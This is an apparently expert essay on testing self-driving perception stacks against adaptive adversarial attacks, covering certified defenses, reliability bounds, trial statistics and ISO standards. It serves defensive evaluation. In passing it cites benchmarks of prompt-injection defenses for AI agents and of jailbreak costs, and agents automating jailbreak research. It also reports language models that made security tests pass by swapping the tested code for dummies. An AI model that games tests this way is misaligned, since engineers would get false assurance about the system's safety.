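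Dbouk and Shanbhag cite game-theoretic results showing that a randomized classifier can be more robust than any fixed one. The table is consistent with that, but its last column shows that running both detectors and accepting a report from either does better than the coin toss against every pattern, assuming the two miss independently once the pattern is fixed. The coin toss does worse because it uses only one detector's report. However, it takes less computation, since the car runs one network instead of two. It also causes fewer ghosts, because its ghost rate is the average of the two detectors' rates rather than roughly their sum.

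How often the car chooses between its two detectors at random also matters. Suppose the car chooses by coin toss, and a pattern always fools one detector and never the other. If each car chooses once per journey, half the cars miss the van completely, and the chance that at least one of five passing cars does is 97%. If the car chooses again for every frame, the misses are independent over time, because the coin toss causes them. But a tracker that needs six detections in a row would have only about a one-in-three chance of starting a track within the 1.8 seconds the car has to react. The tracker's rule would have to change for the car to benefit from the random choice.

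### Proofs that cover every attack in a set

A *certified defense* comes with a mathematical proof that no attack inside a stated set can change its output, so a better search of that set can't find a successful attack that the tester missed.

PatchCleanser (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, protects an image classifier against one patch of limited size, whatever is printed on it and wherever it is. It uses a set of grey square masks placed so that at least one completely covers any patch of that size. The classifier labels the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they don't, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, adds every other mask in turn, and accepts the minority label only if it stays the same each time.

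The guarantee applies to every image that the classifier labels correctly under all possible pairs of masks, and it holds however the attacker designs the patch. With 36 masks, checking an image takes 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image. One mask covers the patch, and with that mask the classifier gives the right label, so a wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the second round either, because one of the second masks also covers the patch. When the first mask covers the patch, the right label is unanimous in the second round, because the patch stays covered whichever second mask is added.

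For a square patch covering 2% of the picture, the proof held for 62.1% of ImageNet test images, while the system labelled 83.9% correctly without an attack. The remaining images have no guarantee, although a successful attack on them may not exist. An attacker who can choose the scene can look for a scene that isn't certified. The size limit is also a problem on a road, because a printed sheet that fills 0.5% of the image at 20 metres fills 2% at 10 metres and exceeds the limit at closer range.

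ObjectSeeker (2023), from some of the same researchers, adapts masking to object detectors. It draws many lines across the image, masks each side of each line in turn, and keeps objects that the detector finds in any of the masked images. If a patch lies beside a pedestrian, at least one mask removes the patch and leaves the pedestrian visible. A pattern on the van's doors is harder to defend against, because any mask that covers the pattern also covers part of the van. The certificate applies only to hiding attacks, and accepting boxes from many masked images gives an attacker more chances to create a ghost.

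For small changes spread over the whole input, the main method is *randomized smoothing*. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. If a share *p* of the copies, more than half, produces the winning answer, no disturbance shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can change the vote. With σ at 0.43 and *p* at 99%, that distance is 1.0. The same formula gave the distance to the nearest failure of a layer with a straight-edged failure set. For the vote, the straight edge is the worst possible case, so the distance becomes a guaranteed minimum. (The system can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.)

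*CEAR* (2026) applies this kind of certificate to an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks. One way of weighting the networks certified more images against small changes when the ensemble was confident, while another gave larger guaranteed distances when it was not confident. Because the proof covers the combined output, it doesn't require the networks to fail independently.

COMMIT (2024) extends smoothing to systems that fuse camera and LiDAR. It adds different amounts of noise to the two sensors' data and divides the possible movements of an object into small cells, so that it can prove a minimum detection quality for every position or angle in the range. In driving-simulator tests, the certified performance of fused systems was up to 48.39% higher than that of single-sensor systems. The certificate covers turned or shifted vehicles but not printed patterns, foil boards or objects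 with an optimized shape, so it doesn't apply to any of the joint attacks on camera, LiDAR and radar.

In a stack that needs only one working layer, a certificate for one layer rules out joint failure under any attack the certificate covers, no matter how badly the other layers do. That leaves the scenes in which no layer has a certificate. If the camera lacks one in 38% of scenes and the LiDAR in 40%, multiplying the two rates gives 15%, but the true overlap can be anything from zero to 38%. The tester can measure it by counting those scenes, without searching for attacks.

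### One channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which two probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

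Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe A by its failure rate *p*_A, the probability that it fails on a randomly selected demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act. They describe B by *p*_B, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

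P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B

The last step is exact because B's imperfection is part of its design, which is the same on every demand. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next randomly selected demand. Ordinary failures of A and B aren't independent in this way, since a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, so B is more likely to fail too.

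If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of demands, or 1 in 20,000. This bound is proven, though it is weaker than the one that multiplying two small failure rates would give.

Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes, which gives a bound of roughly *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. With values they consider plausible (1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*_A and 1 in 100 for *p*_B), the bound is 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for *p*_B, can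 be at least 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference.

In a car, A could be the main perception system and B a small program that brakes when radar shows something solid ahead and closing fast. A neural network is a poor candidate for B, because a claim of perfection needs evidence such as a formal proof of the code. The rule connecting the channels must also be simple. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run empty, although the other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty control computer was not sending its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless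 both control computers had failed. A radar brake that waits for the camera to confirm an obstacle has the same weakness, because it will not brake if the camera misses the obstacle.

The two channels' unnecessary actions add up, as ghost detections do across Mobileye's subsystems, so channel B must also almost never act when no action is needed.

The product is exact only if demands arrive independently of B's flaw. An attacker who has found the flaw violates that assumption by choosing inputs that trigger it. A's failure rate on random demands doesn't predict its failure rate on those inputs, so the bound has to use A's worst-case rate under attack. If the best attack defeats A on 90% of approaches, the bound is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, which is 900 times the figure for random demands.

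The 5% bound still holds and, unlike an attack success rate, doesn't rise with repeated attempts. Repetition can push A's contribution to 100%, but B either has a flaw or doesn't, however many times the attacker tries. If B does have a flaw, every car with the same design has it, and the attacker can exploit it repeatedly.

This assumes that "perfect" covers whatever the attacker can do to the sensor. Littlewood and Rushby apply the word to the whole channel, not just its software. Even if someone proved that the braking program reacts correctly to every radar signal, foil boards would still keep the signal from arriving. Against an attacker with such boards, a brake that relies on a radar like the one in Zhu and colleagues' road tests is known to be imperfect. Its *p*_B is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than A's worst case.

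## What test would justify multiplying per-layer failure rates?

Testing each layer separately can't justify multiplying the failure rates, however thorough the tests are, because it doesn't show how often the layers fail on the same attack. Testing the whole stack does show this, but it also measures the joint failure rate directly, so the product is no longer needed as an estimate. It is still worth calculating the product as a prediction to compare with the measured rate.

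Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote the best-known guidance on testing against adaptive attackers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist of mistakes that had made weak defenses look strong. They doubt that many attackers have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but they recommend using attacks to find accidental failures too rare for random tests to reveal.

Their checklist assumes a single defended model. The following protocol extends it to a vehicle's stack. The extensions combine lessons from the experiments on stacks and vehicles, and are not established practice.

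| Step | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the threat model and the attacker's budget | Carlini and colleagues |
| 2. Define failure at the vehicle | Extension |
| 3. Attack each layer alone, then the whole stack, with equal effort | Attacking the full defense is from the checklist, equal effort is an extension |
| 4. Record every layer's outcome in every trial | Extension, with a precedent in tests of AI agents |
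| 5. Report the joint rate, the conditional rates and *c*, with confidence intervals | Extension |
| 6. Remove layers one at a time | Carlini and colleagues |
| 7. Check that the attack itself works | Checklist, extended to joint attacks |
| 8. Bring in independent attackers and repeat after each update | Outside re-testing is from the checklist, repetition is an extension |

### What to settle before the first attack

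In their threat model, Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, but only one that is easy to replace and that an attacker can't work out by querying the system. A new random choice of detector for each journey meets both conditions. The parameters of a network installed in every car of the same model do not, because anyone can buy one of the cars and study it.

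The attacker's budget should allow ample computing and set specific limits on everything else. As Carlini and colleagues point out, there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps of a gradient search but not 1,000. Materials, access to a car and time on a test track are more meaningful limits. For the broken-down van, the attacker might have a copy of the car's software, a month of computing, five days on a track, one printed sheet of up to a square metre and one rigid panel of the same size.

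The outcome that matters is whether the car hits the van, so a layer fails on an approach if it gives no usable warning by the last point at which braking would prevent the crash, about 43 metres from the van in the earlier example. If one working layer is enough, the car should crash only on approaches where every layer fails. If it crashes more often, the fault is in the rule that combines the layers, which may be discarding a correct warning. Li and colleagues counted misses by two detectors, so their 64% joint miss rate does not translate directly into a crash rate.

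The tester also has to measure ordinary driving with the same software and settings, because a car that brakes for every shadow would never hit the van. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses that protect AI agents from hidden instructions, shows that a low attack success rate can mislead on its own. A filter called ProtectAI held the success rate of fixed attacks to between 6% and 8% on two models, but each agent completed only 1.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 47% and 37% without a defense. For a car, the equivalent measure is unnecessary hard stops per thousand kilometres.

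### Equal effort and complete records

Each search should get the attacker's whole budget, whether it targets one layer or the whole stack, because a real attacker would use everything available on whatever they had to fool. The likely mistake is to attack single layers with mature tools and the stack with an improvised one, which makes the joint failure rate too low and the product of the per-layer rates look cautious when it isn't. In the experiment with four digit-reading networks, changing how the search balanced the networks raised the joint failure rate from 48% to 90%.

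After the search, the tester freezes the attack and counts its successes on new approaches. If someone tries fifty patterns and reports the best score from those same trials, that score is partly due to luck.

If the tester has several joint attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining their results example by example. Suppose three attacks each work at 20% of sites. Together they may work at between 20% and 60% of sites, and an attacker who can rehearse will choose the right one for each site. Reporting only the highest average success rate of any single attack would give 20%.

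The test has to record a result for every layer, even when an earlier layer has already responded. If the camera detects the van early, the car slows down and the emergency brake isn't needed, so its outcome is missing from that trial. One solution is to hold the car's speed constant until the last safe braking point while every layer logs what it would have done.

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen and colleagues kept records of this kind for defenses of AI agents. They logged each defense's inputs and outputs, took five stacks of four defenses, and ran every smaller stack that kept the same order. This made 66 variants, after removing duplicates and adding an undefended agent, and each variant had 280 runs on the same tasks and attacks. They also used the records to find out why one stack had made the agent nearly useless. The agent failed 38 ordinary tasks, 30 because of interactions between defenses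 and only six because of a fault that a single defense also showed on its own, so testing each defense separately would have missed most of these problems.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the stack fails with probability *q* in each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%, and for small *q* it is about

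ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a joint failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1%. This is enough to confirm the product of two 10% rates, but the number of trials rises quickly as the layers improve:

| Per-layer failure rates | Product | Joint trials needed, all without failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers at 10% | 1% | 300 |
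| Three layers at 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Two layers at 1% | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Three layers at 1% | 0.0001% | 3 million |

At 100 approaches a day on a test track, 300 trials take three days and three million take 82 years. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths and concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their calculation that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles (three divided by the rate) without a death.

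The 3/*n* rule is a poor approximation below about 30 trials. With five trials and no failures, the exact upper bound is 45%. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI models attack other models over several rounds. Most combinations of frontier models had only five contests, and the paper warns against treating zero successes as a guarantee of robustness.

A stack can also be as good as the product predicts and still fail this test. If its true joint failure rate is exactly 1%, it gets through 300 trials without a joint failure only 5% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 0.07%, thirteen times lower. Showing that the dependence factor *c*, the joint rate divided by the product, is close to 1 requires observing some joint failures. If 17 joint failures occur in 1,700 trials, the estimated joint rate is 1%, with an upper bound of about 1.5%. For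 two layers known to fail 10% of the time each, *c* is then at most about 1.5. The same precision for three layers that each fail 1% of the time takes 17 million trials.

Confidence intervals should come from the binomial distribution, not from the bell-curve formula. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes earlier test-mileage calculations for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With no failures, the simplest version of that formula gives an interval from zero to zero. For *c*, which combines several measured rates, the tester can repeatedly draw a random sample of trials from the records, with replacement, and recalculate *c* each time. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate interval if there are enough joint failures.

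All of this assumes independent trials. Ten approaches at each of 30 sites make 300 approaches, but if a pattern either always or never works at a given site, the test contains only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 1%. Frames from the same approach are even less independent.

A sample of 60 can be enough to show that a defense loses most of its protection when the attacker adapts, though it is far too small to establish a rate of one in a thousand. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used 60 web-shop pages to test ways of cleaning attacked images before an AI agent reads them. With JPEG compression as the defense, the agent was right on 40% of the pages (interval 28% to 52%) when the attacker didn't know about the compression. When the attack took the compression into account, this fell to 8% (interval 2% to 17%).

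### Removing layers

Removing a layer shows how much it contributes only if the tester then searches for a new attack on the smaller stack, because the old attack may still use part of its budget against the removed layer.

If any working layer can stop the crash, every attack that beats the full stack also beats any subset of its layers. The best attack on a subset must therefore succeed at least as often as the best attack on the full stack. If the measured rate is lower, the search for attacks on the subset was too weak. This check works only if the layers observe the input without changing it. The defenses in *DefenseComposer* rewrite the text that the agent reads, and one attack that a search had tailored to the four-defense stack succeeded with the defenses in place but failed without them. A fusion network that mixes camera and LiDAR features could behave the same way.

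Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing everything meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, something else is blocking it, such as a step in the code that spoils the gradient.

### Testing the attack

A low attack success rate can mean either a strong stack or a weak attack. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for the symptoms of a failed search described earlier, such as a success rate that stays below 100% when the budget is unlimited. For the van, an unlimited attack could delete it from all the sensor data in a simulator. If the stack still appears to detect the van, the test is broken. Doubling the number of search steps should also barely change the success rate. If the rate rises noticeably, the original search stopped too early. The attack on the pedestrian figures in *Agent-OBJ* was still improving when it reached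 its limit, so it would fail this check.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines SABRE, an image defense that broke after one line of code was corrected. In SABRE's original evaluation, the defended network was more accurate under 100 steps of attack than under one, a clear sign that the attack's search had failed. The evaluation also included no adaptive attack and no tests that removed components to see what each contributed.

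Likewise, a joint attack on a stack must do at least as well as simpler attacks. The tester runs the attacks made for single layers, random changes and any published attacks against the whole stack. If one of them succeeds where the joint attack failed, the joint search missed an attack that works. The tester should compare results approach by approach, because a joint attack can have the best average and still miss easy cases.

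*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that researchers have developed numerical indicators that an evaluation may have failed. A more direct check, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for new attack methods, is to build a deliberately flawed model and see whether the attack breaks it. For a car, engineers could alter each layer to ignore objects with a particular combination of colour, shape and tilt, without telling the attackers the combination. A search that can't find this weakness provides little evidence that the real stack has none.

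When an adaptive attack does little better than a fixed one, the tester needs a different attack. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, tried *AutoDojo*'s automated attack in one setting and found little improvement over the original attacks. It therefore leaves that setting out of its adaptive results and says a broader test would need more effective attack strategies. Reporting the result with that warning would have been more useful, because readers could have seen how strong an attack the defense had faced.

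### Other attackers and later versions

The engineers who built a stack are poorly suited to attack it because they tend to test the weaknesses they already thought of. Before writing each of their thirteen attacks, Tramèr and colleagues read the defense's paper and code for reasons it might fail. Such work is uncommon. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested defenses for every ten that proposed them.

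In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three AI models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in the first round, but 8% to 19% of the time over 15 rounds in which the attacker could respond to earlier answers.

Results apply to the software version that the attackers tested. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor agrees with the engineer Phil Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume that nothing changes. The contributor adds that calculations based on this assumption can still expose claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions. After an update, replaying old attacks is an easy first check, but it only tests the new version against a static attacker. A retrained network may resist an old attack pattern but fall to a slightly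 different one, so the tester has to search for new attacks, starting from the old ones to save time.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* can measure rare joint failures without millions of trials. It divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common, then multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. For the van, each stage could be a distance that the car reaches without a warning from any layer.

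The tester starts 1,000 simulated approaches with the same disguise but random light, sensor noise and car position. Suppose no layer has detected the van by the first checkpoint in 100 of them. The simulator copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, gives each copy new random noise and runs them to the next checkpoint. If the van is still undetected in a tenth of the runs at each of six checkpoints, the estimated joint failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

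Each factor is a conditional failure rate, so the chain rule allows multiplying them without assuming independence. In the ideal case, the 6,000 partial simulations give an estimate with a standard error of about 23%, and direct simulation would need more than 18 million approaches to match it. In practice, the method saves fewer simulations because copies of the same approach share a history. It saves none if the pattern and the light determine the outcome at the start, since every copy then ends the same way.

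The estimate from splitting also applies only to the mix of attacks simulated. In the earlier example with three disguises used equally often, splitting would correctly give the joint rate of 9%, but an attacker who always used the odd-shaped panel succeeded 20% of the time. More simulations would only make the 9% more precise. Splitting should therefore be used after the search, when the attack is fixed and the remaining uncertainty comes from weather, noise and timing.

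### Three claims that a company could defend

The simplest defensible claim is a joint failure rate measured directly, such as "under this attack, the car hits the van on fewer than 1% of approaches". It requires no assumptions about the layers or how they depend on each other. But showing a very low rate takes many trials, because even *n* trials without a failure only show that the rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

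A company can instead multiply conditional rates. Suppose that the camera misses the van on 900 of 1,000 approaches, the LiDAR misses it on 90 of those 900, and the emergency brake works on all 90. The upper bound for the brake's conditional failure rate is 3.3%, and 90% × 10% × 3.3% is 0.3%. A direct count of no crashes in 1,000 approaches gives the same bound, so keeping separate records doesn't save any trials. The company saves trials only by creating more in which the first two layers have already failed, as splitting does. If each of the three rates has a 95% upper bound, all three bounds may hold together only 85% of the time, so the company needs confidence of about 98.3% in each bound to be 95% sure of the product.

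Both of these claims concern attacks somebody has tried. To cover untried attacks, a company can multiply the layers' worst-case failure rates, provided the layers fail independently once the attack and the conditions are fixed. Attack tests can't establish those worst-case rates, so both the rates and the independence have to come from a certificate or from physics. Suppose a proof limits the camera's failures to 40% of approaches under any printed sheet within the budget, and the laws of reflection limit the radar's to 10% under any panel. If the remaining failures come from unrelated electronic noise in the two sensors, the joint failure rate is at most 4%.

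Of these claims, only this one multiplies the layers' own failure rates and still holds against an adaptive attacker, but it is also the hardest to support. Carlini and colleagues note that a proof usually covers only a specific set of examples. Extending the camera's 40% to new roads would therefore require sampling again.

### A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists

The main objection to the protocol is that it can't show that a stack is secure, even when carried out perfectly. After a thousand failed searches, the next one could still succeed. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help because it bounds the success rate only for the attacks in the test, not for those nobody has thought of.

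The usual reply is to tie the claim to the attacker's effort. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, does this for AI models' safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. It found universal jailbreaks for two models, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. It found none for the other two and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. A comparable claim for a car would be that no attack within a stated budget of computing hours and track days caused a crash on more than 1% of approaches.

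That is a meaningful claim, and much better than a bare percentage. But FAR.AI says that its figure is not a certificate of safety and assumes an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. With cars, later attackers may also be able to reuse what the first one found. If someone spends 100,000 euros on finding a pattern and posts it online, the next attacker only has to print it.

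The price of a search also changes as AI systems learn to do the work. *AutoAdvExBench* gives AI agents the code of 51 published image defenses and 24 simplified ones written as exercises, and counts a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half the normal level. In the March 2025 version, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, and the best agent broke 21% of the published defenses. It often failed at ordinary programming, and it got only 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated software library. In the final version, later that year, a single newer model broke 30% and all the agents together broke 37%. Those models are more than a year old and current ones program far better, so these figures underestimate what agents can do now.

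In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed an attack on a single harmful request to a safety filter. The attack then worked on up to 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning known methods, and did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. A great deal of research on attacking cameras and LiDAR is public, so agents targeting cars could draw on a similar library. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses a vision-language model to examine images and a language model to combine and adjust attacks on fake-image detectors. *Agent-OBJ* has already brought automation to vehicle perception, using a language model to run a joint attack on two vehicle detectors.

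Automated attacks don't always succeed. *AutoDojo* raised the success rate against the ProtectAI filter from 8% to 19% on one model but had little effect on two other defenses. One of them, ROPE, also let the agent do most of its normal work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that human experts broke language-model defenses on which automated attacks had failed. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), language models wrote security tests for the Autoware driving system. The tests rarely compiled at first. Compiler-guided repairs fixed that, but largely by replacing the code under test with dummy versions, so the tests ran without testing the real code. A company that uses AI agents as attackers therefore has to confirm that they attacked the real stack.

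The reply still holds after this evidence, but in a narrower form. A claim about how much effort an attack takes should include a date, and it shouldn't rely on attackers lacking skill or patience, since both are becoming easier to obtain. Limits on physical access, materials and the number of passes in front of a real car will probably last longer, as long as the attacker can't practise on a copy of the software. *Claudini* proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for testing any defense. That seems right for cars too, with human experts also testing the defenses.

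### A filled-in example

In this invented example, a stack has a camera layer, a LiDAR layer and an emergency brake with its own radar, and any one of them can prevent the crash. The attackers have the budget described for the van. Each row of the table covers 500 new simulated approaches, each in a different scene. The single-layer percentages show how often each layer failed to give a warning in time.

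| Attack | Camera | LiDAR | Brake | Product | All three fail | 95% limits | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 of 500 | below 0.6% | unknown |
| Published camera pattern | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.003% | 0 of 500 | below 0.6% | unknown |
| Built against the camera | 80% | 4% | 2% | 0.06% | 0 of 500 | below 0.6% | unknown |
| Built against the LiDAR | 12% | 60% | 5% | 0.4% | 4 (0.8%) | 0.2–2.0% | 2.2 |
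| Built against the brake | 10% | 8% | 40% | 0.3% | 3 (0.6%) | 0.1–1.7% | 1.9 |
| Built against all three | 70% | 50% | 36% | 12.6% | 120 (24%) | 20–28% | 1.9 |

The 500 trials in the first row are too few to confirm that the three layers fail together only once in a million approaches. They produced no joint failures, but *c* could still be as high as 6,000. The rows for the LiDAR and the brake have too few joint failures to distinguish their values of *c* from 1. Under the joint attack, the 95% interval for *c* is about 1.7 to 2.1, so the layers tend to fail together.

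The conditional rates show which layers tend to fail together. The LiDAR failed on 210 of the 350 approaches where the camera failed, or 60%, compared with 50% overall. The brake failed on 120 of those 210, or 57%, compared with 36% overall. The engineers would next look for something those 120 approaches have in common, such as rain or a particular angle.

The attack passes its checks. Halving the size of the panel lowers its success rate to 11%, while doubling the computing time raises it only to 25%. On every approach where the joint attack fails, attacks on a single layer also fail to beat the stack. The attackers then remove one layer at a time and search again. The car crashes on 55% of approaches without the brake, 35% without the LiDAR, and 28% without the camera. Because 500 trials are too few to distinguish 28% from the original 24%, the camera adds little protection against this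 attacker.

When attacks targeted one layer at a time, the highest failure rates for the three layers were 80%, 60% and 40%. Multiplying these gives 19%, which is below the measured 24%. Multiplying the rates from ordinary driving gives a figure 240,000 times too low. The company can defend the claim that, in scenes like those tested, the best attack found within this budget against this version of the software causes a crash on 20% to 28% of approaches.

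## What do automotive standards ask of a claim that layers are independent?

A company that wants approval for an automated car has to defend its claims to assessors and authorities, who work from published standards. The introduction to ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) divides the causes of a crash among three of these. It assigns electronic and software faults to ISO 26262, weaknesses in systems without a fault to ISO 21448, and attacks on a vehicle's security to ISO/SAE 21434. An attacker who hides the broken-down van with a printed pattern deliberately exploits a weakness in a system without a fault, but the usual rules for relying on a second layer are in ISO 26262, so none of the three standards covers the whole claim that the layers are independent.

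### Splitting a strict requirement

ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, meaning protection against malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Lesser hazards need only ordinary quality management (QM).

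*ASIL decomposition* lets a company split a strict requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. Suppose the requirement to brake for a stationary vehicle has level D. According to No Magic, which makes engineering software that applies the rule, the company can split it into C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

This doesn't multiply two failure rates, although it looks similar, because an ASIL isn't a failure rate. For software, an ASIL determines how rigorous the development methods must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's approach, contrasts ASILs with the levels in the general industrial standard IEC 61508, each of which corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. The paper proposes a similar mapping for cars.

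Decomposition is allowed only if each element can meet the original requirement alone and the elements are sufficiently independent, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Without sufficient independence, each element keeps the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

According to the BMW framework, no perception channel alone fully satisfies a requirement to avoid a collision, because every camera, LiDAR or radar channel sometimes misses an object. The framework therefore keeps each channel at the original level, even though the others back it up. A company can't cite decomposition as a reason to multiply its sensors' miss rates.

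To show independence, the company carries out an *analysis of dependent failures*. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes this as checking whether a single event or cause could violate a safety goal despite the supposed independence. The analysis has to cover common-cause failures, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as failures of several elements from one event or root cause, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. For a camera system and a radar brake, engineers would look for problems such as a shared power supply or clock, or a software crash in one that blocks the other.

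ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions and "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems (ISO, 2018). A foil-covered board that hides a van from both camera and radar is also a common cause in the everyday sense, but a network that misses the van may be working as designed. The analysis can therefore be complete by this standard without considering any attacks. The 2018 edition added "references to cyber security" (ISO, 2018, foreword), but its scope is still malfunctioning behaviour.

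That second edition is still current, though ISO lists it as due for revision. The vocabulary part of a third edition reached its second working draft in March 2026 (ISO, 2026).

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It deals with systems that behave dangerously without having a fault, for instance because a network can't recognize a vehicle against a low sun. The standard calls the network's weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the low sun a *triggering condition*. It also defines a *multiple-point functional insufficiency*, a weakness that causes dangerous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. This is close to a joint failure of several layers.

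The BMW framework shows how a company can analyse such combinations. In its opening example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect the person. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing that rate directly would take about 100,000 trials. The framework starts by assuming independence and then looks for shared causes of failure. Stationary objects can be hard to detect with both radar and LiDAR because the software has difficulty separating them from the background. Rain both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. Even a factor with a weak effect on each sensor belongs in the model if it affects several of them.

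This is much better than multiplying average rates, but the model's inputs describe how often conditions occur in traffic, and fleet data can't show how often an attacker will create a condition on purpose.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse leaves out "use of the system with the intention to cause harm". If a van happens to carry a panel whose shape hides it from the sensors, the panel is a triggering condition that the company has to consider, but if somebody mounts the same panel to cause a crash, the case belongs to security. Engineers can reuse their analysis of the accidental panel in the security case, but not their conclusion that it is too rare to matter.

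The 2022 first edition of ISO 21448 is due for revision. Work on a new draft began on 3 July 2026, and cybersecurity threats are still outside its scope (ISO, 2026).

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning and puts more weight on data and development tools. In the BMW framework's example, engineers following the specification train the camera, LiDAR and radar networks on separate datasets so that they are less likely to fail together. This is sensible but limited evidence of independence, since separate data lowered the failure correlation only modestly in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment. According to the framework, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into an error rate for the AI component, which is the difficult part for a stack. The specification can't replace a security analysis, because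 it builds on two standards that leave attacks to security engineers.

### Rating an attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434 is the security standard. Its first edition has been published (ISO, 2021), and *Roadmap and development status* (Krzeszewski, 2025) describes a second edition in development. Analysts using it identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible attack paths, and rate each path's *feasibility* as very low, low, medium or high. They combine the feasibility rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

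The standard doesn't prescribe one way to rate feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the three example methods it gives. The most detailed one adds up points for the attacker's time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment. More points mean a harder attack, so feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more.

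Here is how an analyst might score a printed pattern for the van, before and after its inventor posts it online:

| Factor | Inventing the pattern | Printing the posted file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
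| Total | 28 (very low feasibility) | 1 (high feasibility) |

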